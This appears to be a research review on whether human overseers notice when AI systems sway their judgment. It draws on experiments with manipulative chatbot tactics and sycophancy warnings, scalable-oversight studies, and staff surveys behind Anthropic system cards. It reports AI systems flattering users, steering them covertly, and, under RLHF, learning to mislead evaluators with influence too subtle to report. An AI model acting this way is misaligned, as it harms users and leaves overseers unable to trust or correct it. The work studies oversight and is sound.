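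These are group averages, though, so the people who reported more influence may not be the ones whose rankings changed. Another of the paper's results suggests that reported influence was only loosely related to actual change. Participants who had started further from the chatbot's ranking moved further toward it (a correlation of 0.40), but they didn't reliably report more influence (0.12). Some of this gap is to be expected, because a person who already agreed with the chatbot couldn't move closer to it but could truthfully say that the conversation had influenced her by making her more certain.

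The people who started furthest from the chatbot's ranking moved the most, but they were also less likely to think the ranking was right (−0.23). Tailoring did not detectably change how people rated the chatbot's intelligence, trustworthiness or correctness. An overseer may therefore be right that a model's case didn't impress her and still have moved toward its position.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that recognising influence is different from resisting it. Participants noticed the tailoring: their agreement that the chatbot had drawn on their personal situation rose from 3.39 to 5.57 out of 7. They still changed their rankings more often. But the researchers asked about influence only after the final ranking. By then, someone who had changed her mind could infer that the conversation had influenced her, but it was too late for that knowledge to protect her. A stronger test would prompt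 some people to look for influence before they decide. It would also need a task with a right answer, because all six rankings were defensible, so changing one's mind wasn't necessarily an error.

### Resisting a tactic without recognising it

People can also resist an AI system's steering without showing any sign of having recognised it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) studied "dark patterns", ways of talking that exploit people's mental shortcuts to steer them. They had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used ten such tactics at set points. It flattered the user, promoted one brand over another, claimed human memories, slipped in topics nobody had raised, or encouraged something harmful. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative.

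Four in five participants flagged none of the ten. The tactics were mostly present, since two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the script and each confirmed a tactic in 45 of 51 scripted messages. But a missing flag is weak evidence that someone noticed nothing, because flagging was optional and only some participants had read definitions of the tactics beforehand.

The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. One group had no help, and two read about the tactics in advance. In the other two groups, when a separate AI model detected a tactic, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and asked the participant to think again. One of these groups could dismiss the dog's prompt, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

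| Help given | Tactics flagged | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Read about the tactics | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Read about the tactics and wrote an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat, dismissible | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings during the chat, reply required | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warnings reliably reduced how often people followed the chatbot. They didn't increase flagging, and people in that group were no more likely to say afterwards that the chatbot had used such tactics. Half of the participants without help chose a hotel that the chatbot had praised, even though it cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those given the dismissible warnings.

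The 71.7% figure doesn't measure influence, because people would have accepted some of the suggestions even if the chatbot had made them neutrally. The hotel choice is better evidence of influence, since people had little other reason to make it. The warnings may also have made people more cautious in general. The dog barked about four times per person at messages that weren't scripted to contain a tactic, and a participant who had learned to distrust the chatbot would turn down good suggestions as well as bad ones. People may not have bothered to flag a message when the dog had already barked at it.

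With those reservations, the results suggest that an overseer's awareness of influence and her resistance to it need to be measured separately. Participants flagged flattery only 4% of the time, and they followed the chatbot in 77% of the choices that came with it, more than for any other tactic. They flagged claims to human memories most often, at 14%, but still followed 73% of those suggestions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe an earlier shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that an assistant was steering them toward sponsored products. Labelling the products as "Sponsored" didn't significantly reduce the effect.

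### Do warnings and AI literacy help?

Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user, is a particular concern because people like the systems that flatter them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that, in a 2026 *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, while increasing their trust in the system and their preference for it. A user who trusts a system because it agrees with her has little reason to suspect that it has changed her judgment.

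The obvious remedy is to warn people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each of 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label, and others saw one of three banners above the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added to this warning that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

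Labeling the chatbot only as an AI made no detectable difference. The table shows the effects of the other two labels compared with no label, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the last two rows.

| | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's ethics | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
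| Belief that one had been in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The warnings made people slightly more sceptical of the chatbot but didn't reliably change what they thought of their own behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between perception and influence, and worry that warnings could give a false sense of protection.

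Ibrahim and colleagues' evidence for the gap is weaker than the title suggests. The effect on people's belief that they had been in the right (−0.08 and −0.09) is nearly as large as the effect on how objective the chatbot seemed (−0.11). The main difference is that the latter narrowly reached statistical significance. The researchers had decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the four results in the last two rows, only the stronger warning's effect on willingness to repair the conflict meets that standard. The warnings may have helped a little, but the trial rules out a large benefit, which matters more to anyone hoping to protect overseers with a banner.

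Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same thing with autocomplete. In their second experiment, they told some people about the tool's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. She suggests that people may adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or have one side's arguments more readily in mind. Any of these could explain why the warnings failed, because people who know about the bias have still written the essay and still remember its arguments.

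Warnings have sometimes reduced an AI's influence on people's judgment. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from a biased AI. In the first, the researchers told some participants how often the AI made errors, and in the second they gave some a general warning that it could be wrong. Both groups followed the biased recommendations less and were less likely to pick up the AI's systematic error. In the third experiment, the general warning didn't stop people from following wrong suggestions while they had the AI's help, but it made them less likely to repeat its error when they later worked alone.

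The difference may arise because a classification can be right or wrong, so a warned participant can check the item again and disagree with the AI. She has no similar way to check whether she behaved well in a quarrel or what she thinks of the death penalty. If this explanation is right, warnings should help an overseer more when she verifies a dosage than when she judges whether a risk is acceptable. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation by varying only how easy the answer is to check.

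There is less evidence on AI literacy (people's knowledge of how AI systems work and fail), and it is not very encouraging. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce people's reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that warning labels may give people a false sense of understanding how a system works, which earlier research has linked to greater reliance on AI advice. In the experiment with the cartoon dog, people who were better at telling real news from false news flagged slightly more of the chatbot's tactics (a correlation of 0.19) but followed its suggestions about as often (−0.07). People who trusted AI more followed the suggestions more often (0.22) and reported less manipulation afterwards (−0.33). The researchers measured trust and news judgment after the conversations,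 so the conversations could have affected both.

None of these warnings was designed to make people's reports more accurate. If a warning works, people who deny being influenced are more likely to be right, but only because there is less influence to miss, as with the pharmacist's denials.

### From paid volunteers to expert overseers

Most participants in these studies were members of the public who were paid a small amount to take part online. They wrote one essay, rated four products or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. They were using the AI to get something done, whereas an overseer's task is to judge it. An overseer may be more alert from the start and may know the subject well enough to reject a bad argument. The rates at which these participants missed an influence therefore can't be applied to overseers.

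In one respect, the results are more informative about experts than they seem. Experts have professional reasons to deny being influenced, so it is hard to tell whether the estate agents and doctors described earlier didn't notice the influence or didn't want to admit it. Paid volunteers who rate garbage bags for an imaginary friend have almost nothing to lose by admitting that an AI summary swayed them, so if they still understate its influence, pride is unlikely to be the main reason. More likely, they can't tell, and there is no obvious reason why expertise in medicine or machine learning would fix that.

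The only direct comparison by expertise comes from the investment study, where Rahman and colleagues divided participants by how they described their own experience.

| | Beginner or intermediate (152 people) | Advanced or expert (88 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 52.0% | 38.6% |
| Average movement toward the chatbot's ranking | 1.40 | 0.96 |
| Influence they reported (1–7) | 5.14 | 4.29 |

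The more experienced investors reported less influence and do seem to have moved less, so as a group they were right about the direction of the difference. They may have exaggerated its size, since the gap was d = 0.47 for reported influence and 0.28 for actual movement. With groups this small, the mismatch between those two figures could easily be chance, and the differences in movement were not statistically significant after correction for testing many outcomes. Only nine of the 88 called themselves experts, and nobody checked whether they were.

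A more serious limit is that the studies measured changes within a session, or over a few weeks at most, while an overseer may work with one model for months. Longer contact could help her learn how the model behaves and where it makes mistakes, but it could also distort her judgment more, as it did for the people whose judgments drifted further with each block of dots or faces. Dolan notes that Williams-Ceci and colleagues didn't test whether the change in people's opinions lasts or builds up with repeated use. These experiments therefore provide evidence about influence over single judgments and short runs of them, but little about capture, which by definition has to last.

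## What is known about experts who evaluate AI models?

Recchia and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely studied automation bias and similar biases in scalable oversight. Their own experiments closely resemble an evaluator's situation, but few of their participants were experts in what they judged. Most of the evidence on experts concerns the related question of how much AI has changed their own work.

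### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues began with a 2022 result that had seemed encouraging: Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than people alone or the model alone. Participants said they cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, and Bowman and colleagues thought this had helped. If so, people might be able to supervise a model that knows more than they do.

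The new analysis compared how many messages participants had sent before right and wrong answers.

| | Average messages before a right answer | Average messages before a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, original data | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Factual questions, replication | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Reading comprehension, original data | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Reading comprehension, replication | 4.4 | 4.6 |

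On factual questions, people who questioned the model for longer were more often wrong. On reading comprehension, the length of the conversation made no reliable difference. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

An evaluator who answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest can outscore both the model and herself working alone, even if no one catches an error in the model's reasoning. Suppose she faces 100 yes-or-no questions, knows the answers to 40, and would have to guess the other 60. Alone, she would score about 70. The model is right on three quarters of both the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't, so it scores 75. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the other 60, she scores 40 + 45 = 85.

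Now suppose a better model gets all of her 40 right, and 55 of the other 60. It scores 95 with or without her, because she catches none of its five errors.

The message counts are only indirect evidence for this account. People probably send more messages about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong even if questioning the model helped. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy probably contributed to the 2022 result.

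### When evaluators know that the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language that few people know. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was correct on exactly 75% of the questions.

In the first experiment, 192 online workers each answered four two-option questions. They gave a first answer with a probability, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked (the median was about seven minutes a question), and then answered again. Half began by reading the model's arguments for both options.

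In the second, more demanding experiment, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". Participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up. A separate group of ten did the research without AI.

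| | Share of final answers that were right |
|---|---|
| The model alone, in both experiments | 75% |
| First experiment: conversation with the model | 69% |
| First experiment: arguments for both options, then conversation | 73% |
| Second experiment: model's answer, then online research | 74% |
| Second experiment: the same, with a list of things to look up | 73% |
| Second experiment: online research only (10 people) | 73% |

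People in the first experiment were right 55% of the time before talking to the model, so the conversation clearly helped them. But no group beat the model, and those who only talked to it did reliably worse than they would have by always copying its answer.

Participants did move further toward the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. The researchers measured this movement in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability a participant gave to the model's answer. On average, participants moved 1.51 toward the model when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would move to 82% in the first case and 69% in the second. This is somewhere between what was earlier called good use of the model and plain deference.

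Each participant had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, giving 192 cases. Participants answered 72 of these correctly (38%), whereas guessing would have got about half right. Some of the 72 correct answers owed little to scrutiny, since in 20 cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, and in another 12 the participant was right by mistake, by luck or from some other source. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of all cases, participants drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from what the model told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

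Reading arguments for both options made people move less toward the model's answer, and they were more accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy didn't reliably improve, partly because the model was wrong on only one question in four.

The most worrying result is that, in the second experiment, participants who did their own research became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This was true even of the later participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. An evaluator who confirms four of them may become more confident in the conclusion and truthfully report that she did her own research, even though the error is in a fifth statement that she never checked.

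Another possible explanation is that the questions that mislead a model also have misleading evidence online, which would have led people toward the wrong answer even if they hadn't seen the model's. The ten people who worked without AI are too few to settle this. But they were about as accurate as everyone else, so there is no sign that seeing the model's answer made evaluators less accurate on average.

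Seeing the model's answers may have made participants more alike. The scores of the ten people without AI had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for those who saw only the model's answer. If people had answered 48 questions independently at this level of accuracy, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6. The lower figure suggests that most of those who saw only the model's answer gave the same answers, presumably the model's. Two of the ten people without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of them. With a group this small the pattern is only suggestive, but showing the model's answers to the most accurate people might remove much of their advantage in accuracy.

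Of the 116 people in the second experiment, only 16 had professional experience in medicine and 10 in law. Such experience didn't reliably predict how well people did, but with so few experienced participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues add that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

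Hiding the model's answer from the evaluator wouldn't always prevent it from influencing her. Recchia and colleagues note that evaluators often know what a model would claim without seeing it. If a company asks an evaluator whether its model is telling the truth when it claims to share human values, she already knows the claim, and she also knows that the model is right about most other things.

### How training can select for influence

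GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had not been trained to persuade these particular participants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on evaluators' approval, so the model learns partly from the evaluators' weaknesses.

If c is the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and b the share of wrong answers that they approve, then:

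average approval = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Take two styles of answering, with invented figures.

| | Plain style | Persuasive style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (c) | 70% | 65% |
| Correct answers approved (a) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers approved (b) | 30% | 60% |
| Average approval | 56 + 9 = 65% | 58.5 + 21 = 79.5% |

Training on evaluators' approval would favour the persuasive style, even though its answers are wrong more often. Evaluators would then approve 21 wrong answers in every 100, up from 9. This could happen even if the model had no intent to mislead anyone.

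The same process should favour influence that evaluators can't report. If they mark an answer down whenever they notice flattery, only flattery too subtle for them to notice keeps its reward. Over time, training removes the kinds of influence that evaluators would have reported if asked, so what remains is influence they would have denied. A fall in reported influence during training could therefore mean either that the model had become less manipulative or that its manipulation had become harder to see. This is a prediction from how the training works, and testing it directly would require evaluators' reports from before and after training.

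*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provided early experimental evidence for the first part of the argument. After a model was trained on an imperfect reward, human evaluators with limited time made more errors in judging its answers and programs, and they overestimated its performance. The researchers also trained a model on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. This model became more correct, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. It had not been rewarded for explaining itself well, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. Human approval can therefore be higher or lower than a model's correctness warrants.

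Those models are now far behind the frontier, and the size of the effect in 2024 is weak evidence of its size today. Later work gives some reason to think the underlying problem remains. The 2026 research on sycophancy described earlier found that people trust and prefer systems that agree with them, so a model trained for approval would still be rewarded for agreeing. The experiments by Recchia and colleagues suggest that evaluators can grow more confident in wrong answers even when nobody has trained the model against them.

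### Modelling what the evaluator believes

One response is to treat an evaluator's rating as a verdict on what she believes the model did, which may differ from what it actually did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea mathematically. It opens with an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand to train it to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it appeared to be holding it. The evaluators approved, and the training reinforced the wrong behaviour.

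Lang and Forré assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball, and attaches a value r to each. Let f be how strongly each feature is really present, and b how strongly she believes it is present. Then:

true value = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + …

her rating = b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …

Suppose she values a grasp at 10. The hand hovers in front of the ball, so f is 0, but she believes it has grasped the ball, so b is 1. She therefore rates the behaviour 10 when it is worth 0 to her. Ordinary training credits the 10 to hovering. A developer who knew what she believed could credit the 10 to grasping and train the model to grasp instead.

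To do this, the developer must know which features the evaluator thinks in and how strongly she believes each is present in everything she sees, and must assume that her ratings follow from those beliefs by the weighted sum above. Only her values r are then unknown, but the ratings may not be enough to determine them. If she always believes that a grasp and a smooth movement occur together, a rating of 10 could mean that she values the grasp at 10 and the smooth movement at 0, or both at 5. If she then sees a smooth movement without a grasp and rates it 2, she must value the grasp at 8 and the smooth movement at 2. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across cases to remove this kind of ambiguity.

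They accept that nobody can write down a real person's beliefs this precisely, so they prove that a looser model is enough if it is complete and "covers" the true one, meaning it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one allows. Roughly, weighted sums of its features must be able to reproduce the evaluator's own features in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain most of the concepts a person would use. The work is theoretical, and this last proposal is preliminary.

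A major advantage of this approach is that the evaluator doesn't need to know she is mistaken. But it attributes all of her error to her beliefs and none to her values. The leaflet reviewer described earlier had correct beliefs about the leaflet, but after weeks of reading a model's comments, she changed how much weight she gave to dosages and readability. A belief model would treat the new weights as her real values, and the AI would then be trained to satisfy them. If an AI model estimated the evaluator's beliefs, it might also share blind spots with the model she was judging.

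### What developers said, and what the clock said

The best evidence on how accurately experts report AI's effect on them concerns productivity. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by the evaluator METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task, with roughly equal probability. The developers forecast AI's effect on each task beforehand and estimated its overall effect after the study.

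| | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The measurement is imprecise because the study had only 16 developers. The confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, but even if the true value were +2%, the developers' estimate would be off by 22 percentage points.

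Experts in this trial were asked to estimate what would have happened without the AI, and overseers must make the same kind of judgment to report whether an AI has influenced them. None of the experts evaluated a model or said whether one had changed their opinions. If AI had cut the time by 20%, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 149 minutes without it. According to the trial, it would have taken 100 minutes.

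The developers also had unusually good evidence. They had done many similar tasks with and without AI over the same few months, whereas an overseer may never see the verdicts she would have reached without the model. The slowdown was calculated from the times the developers reported for each task, so these reports were accurate enough to show that the developers were wrong about how long the work would have taken without AI. Their final estimate was close to their original forecast, so they may have been repeating what they expected, much as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted.

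Developers credited the AI with an effect it didn't have, whereas the error that matters most in oversight is denying an influence it did have. Both errors could come from expecting AI to help and not to distort, since someone who expects this may overstate the help and overlook the distortion. In the experiment with moving dots, people reported more influence from the accurate algorithm than from the biased one, though it had changed their answers no more. The trial with developers tested only whether people overstate the help.

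### What METR has found since

The slowdown finding is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI appeared to cut completion time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

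METR thinks these figures are unreliable and that the true speedup is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and another developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

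Any study of influence on overseers could have the same problem, because estimating that influence requires somebody to work without the system. If the evaluators who rely on a model most refuse to work without it, the study will leave out the people it most needs to include.

In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers about how much more valuable AI had made their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. For speed, the median answer was 3 times as fast. METR suspects that people who finish a task quickly with AI often count the full time saved, even when they wouldn't have done the task without AI.

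In the survey, METR asked people how long the same work would have taken without AI and what fraction of its value would have remained. METR had designed the questions so that one answer would be roughly the reciprocal of the other. For example, someone who would have needed two months to match one month's work should say that half the value would have remained. The answers disagreed by a meaningful amount, so people's estimates depended partly on how METR framed the question. An overseer might also give different answers to "did the model change your verdict?" and "would you have reached this verdict alone?"

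METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group. They knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, and METR leans weakly toward thinking this made them more accurate. It also says they may have overcorrected, or may do work that AI helps with less. The same doubt applied to the forensic examiners who admitted bias more readily after training. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that both measured AI's effect on people's productivity and surveyed the same people about it. For future surveys, it recommends asking managers or productivity researchers rather than the workers themselves.

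### Staff surveys as evidence about a model

AI companies have used reports of this kind in their safety assessments. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's abilities and risks. For the card, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research, which would have crossed one of the company's risk thresholds. It asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with using no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. According to METR, Anthropic polled 130 people.

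The cards have also relied on much smaller surveys. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* cites a survey of 18 people, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level research engineer or scientist. If the 18 were a random sample of staff, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from almost zero to about 27%. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, 16 people estimated their productivity gains at 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, according to figures quoted in the online discussion of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If only one person answered 700%, leaving that person out would lower the mean to about 115%.

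Redwood Research, the AI safety group that published the essay, finds it unclear what the fourfold figure means. Taken literally, it means that Anthropic would be as well off if all its technical staff lost their AI tools but worked four times as fast. The essay's title continues "I would radically shorten my timelines", meaning that the writer would expect powerful AI much sooner if this were true.

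Anthropic gave the survey a limited role. It argued that research also depends on computing power, and estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of overall progress. Doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger. If that reasoning is correct, the staff could have been wrong by a wide margin without changing the conclusion.

Two other parts of the assessment relied more heavily on what staff said. One concerned whether AI was the reason Anthropic's capabilities had recently been improving faster. Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind the advances, who said they had made them without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, and also the hardest to substantiate in public. The researchers' answer may well be true, but it is a self-report from people who might reasonably want credit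 for their own work. Project records could help to check it, and Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail.

Anthropic had already found that first impressions could mislead. In the first weeks of use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic investigated, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only the positive claims, so it would have missed cases in which staff gave the model too little credit.

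The overall conclusion that the model did not cross the threshold rested mainly on daily use by Anthropic staff, who had worked with it extensively and did not think it was close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. People who use a model every day probably know its faults better than anyone, so their judgment should count. But months of use could also have changed their standard. As staff hand more of their routine work to a model, they may come to think of research as only the work that remains, and could sincerely keep saying that the model can't replace a researcher. There is no evidence that this happened at Anthropic, but surveying the same staff would be a poor way to find out.

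Claude also helped to assemble the evidence. The card illustrates the new model's limits with examples of its failures, which Anthropic found by using Claude to search and summarise internal reports. People then vetted the examples. Vetting can catch a false or unfair example, but it won't reveal a more serious failure that the search missed.

Later cards have drawn on more evidence. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes internal measures of how much AI is accelerating research, and reports that METR's outside testing agreed with the company's assessment. Measures of output can also help check what staff say. In a July 2026 analysis in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's statement that contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had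 made individual researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate has weaknesses, but it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to imagine working without AI.

### Change over months of work

None of these studies followed experts through months of evaluating a model to see whether their judgment shifted without their noticing. Requarth criticized research on scientists who use AI in their own fields for the same gap. METR's trials lasted months and involved experts, but they measured how long tasks took. The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues measured judgment over several weeks, but its participants were freelancers, most of whom knew little about the subjects.

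The data from that experiment could still provide a first test that doesn't rely on self-reports. Every participant saw the 48 questions in a different random order, so the fortieth question was no harder on average than the fifth. If people moved further toward the model's answer late in the series than early on, including when it was wrong, they were probably learning to defer. A proper study of experts would need to run longer and include a comparison group that did similar work without the model. METR's experience suggests that such a group will be increasingly hard to recruit.

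## What is an overseer's own report still good for?

Reports that are often wrong can still be informative. Doctors use tests that miss many cases, and they can calculate how much each result should change their estimate of the chance that a patient is ill. The same calculation applies when an overseer says whether an AI system influenced her.

### What a denial and an admission are worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system influences 30% of an overseer's verdicts, and that her reports have a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. In 1,000 verdicts:

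- The system influences 300. She admits influence on 120 of these and denies it on 180.
- The system has no effect on 700. She correctly denies influence on 630 of these and mistakenly reports it on 70.

That makes 810 denials and 190 admissions.

probability of influence after a denial = 180 / 810 = 22%

probability of influence after an admission = 120 / 190 = 63%

Before she was asked, the probability that the system had influenced her was 30%. A denial lowers it by only eight points, because she denies influence most of the time whether or not it happened. An admission more than doubles it. In the next table, only the sensitivity changes.

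| Sensitivity | Probability of influence after a denial | After an admission |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 22% | 63% |
| 60% | 16% | 72% |
| 80% | 9% | 77% |
| 95% | 2% | 80% |

If the overseer's sensitivity is 10%, she reports influence equally often whether or not it happened, so her answers provide no information. Her sensitivity would have to be about 89% for a denial to lower the probability of influence from 30% to 5%. The estate agents described earlier had a sensitivity of at most 46%, and the shoppers who read AI summaries had 28%. At the shoppers' sensitivity, a denial would lower the probability from 30% to about 26%.

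Higher specificity would make her denials only slightly more informative. Even if she never reported influence by mistake, there would still be a 20% probability that she had been influenced when she denied it. The value of an admission depends heavily on specificity, though, and at 60% an auditor would learn nothing from one. Asking her twice wouldn't help much, since whatever hid the influence the first time will probably hide it again.

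The invented figures in the example above are plausible. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, gave 727 people a series of tasks designed to produce 11 well-known biases, such as anchoring, and then asked whether and how each bias had influenced them. The correlation between their reports and the actual influence was between 0.3 and 0.45, and in the example the correlation between the overseer's answers and the truth is 0.35. Many combinations of sensitivity and specificity would give a similar correlation, and these people were asked about specific biases, which an overseer may not be. Still, the result is good evidence that people who admit to being influenced are more likely to have been influenced than people who don't.

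### What makes a report better

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed research on influences that people supposedly can't report. They found little convincing evidence for such influences, and they blamed poor questions for much of the apparent evidence. They set out four criteria for a good assessment of awareness:

- **Reliability:** factors that don't affect the judgment, such as a wish to look good, shouldn't affect the answer.
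- **Relevance:** the question should target only information that bears on the judgment.
- **Immediacy:** the question should come during the judgment, if that doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards.
- **Sensitivity:** the person should answer under the best conditions for remembering, for example with the same material in view. (This is a different meaning from the statistical one used above.)

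Asking a leaflet reviewer "Were you influenced?" at the end of the month does badly on all four counts. A yes could embarrass her. To answer, she has to compare her verdict with the one she would have reached without the model's note, when she could more easily report the information she used. She has also forgotten a good deal by then, and she no longer has the leaflet or the note in front of her.

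It would be better to ask her, while both are still open, which evidence decided her score. Morris and colleagues found that people can often report accurately how much weight they gave to listed attributes, so she has a fair chance of answering correctly. Her answer may also expose an influence she hasn't recognised. If she says the dosages were right, the auditor can ask how she knows, and may learn that she took that from the note.

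She should also report what she thought of the leaflet before she saw the model's view. She needs to write this down before opening the note, because if her opinion changes, she may misremember the old one, as the students in the busing discussions did.

A well-timed report can still be wrong. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, their reply to critics, Shanks and Newell accept that people may construct many reports of their reasons after deciding. They add that even when someone reports a reason right away, it is hard to establish that the reason caused the decision.

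### Reasons now and causes earlier

Newell and Shanks use the relevance criterion to reinterpret the experiment with identical stockings. Shoppers usually looked at the pairs from left to right. Suppose each shopper preferred the current pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before. She would end up with the last pair, and she would be right to say that she had chosen by quality. Position would have affected only the order in which she looked. On this view, someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one seen on Thursday isn't unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

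Newell and Shanks distinguish proximal causes, which are present when a person decides, from the distal causes that produced them. A diner may order spinach because she believes it is healthy, but have forgotten that her mother told her so. Newell and Shanks think it would be wrong to call her decision unconscious, because she can report the belief behind it.

This is a reasonable position on consciousness, but oversight also requires knowing where an overseer's reasons came from. The reviewer who came to value readability from the model's comments could report her reasons perfectly, and no question about them would reveal their source. Better questions can therefore improve her reports about the current case much more than her reports about a gradual change in her standards.

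### Asking for the other verdict

If an auditor asks about influence directly, the wording matters a great deal. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) compared two ways of asking Americans how a piece of information had affected their opinions. One asked whether it made them more or less supportive. The other asked people who had seen the information for their opinion, and then for the opinion they would have given without it. People who hadn't seen it gave their opinion, and then the opinion they would give if they knew it. Because the study randomized who saw the information before giving their opinion, it could also measure the information's real average effect.

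One example concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator accused of sexual harassment. When asked how the accusation changed their support, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. The accusation actually hardly affected Democrats' support, but it lowered Republicans' support by about two points on a seven-point scale. Graham and Coppock think many people answered a different question, with Democrats saying that they opposed him and Republicans that they still supported him. When people instead estimated what their other answer would have been, their estimates were still wrong but much closer, implying a fall of about half a point among Democrats and one point among Republicans.

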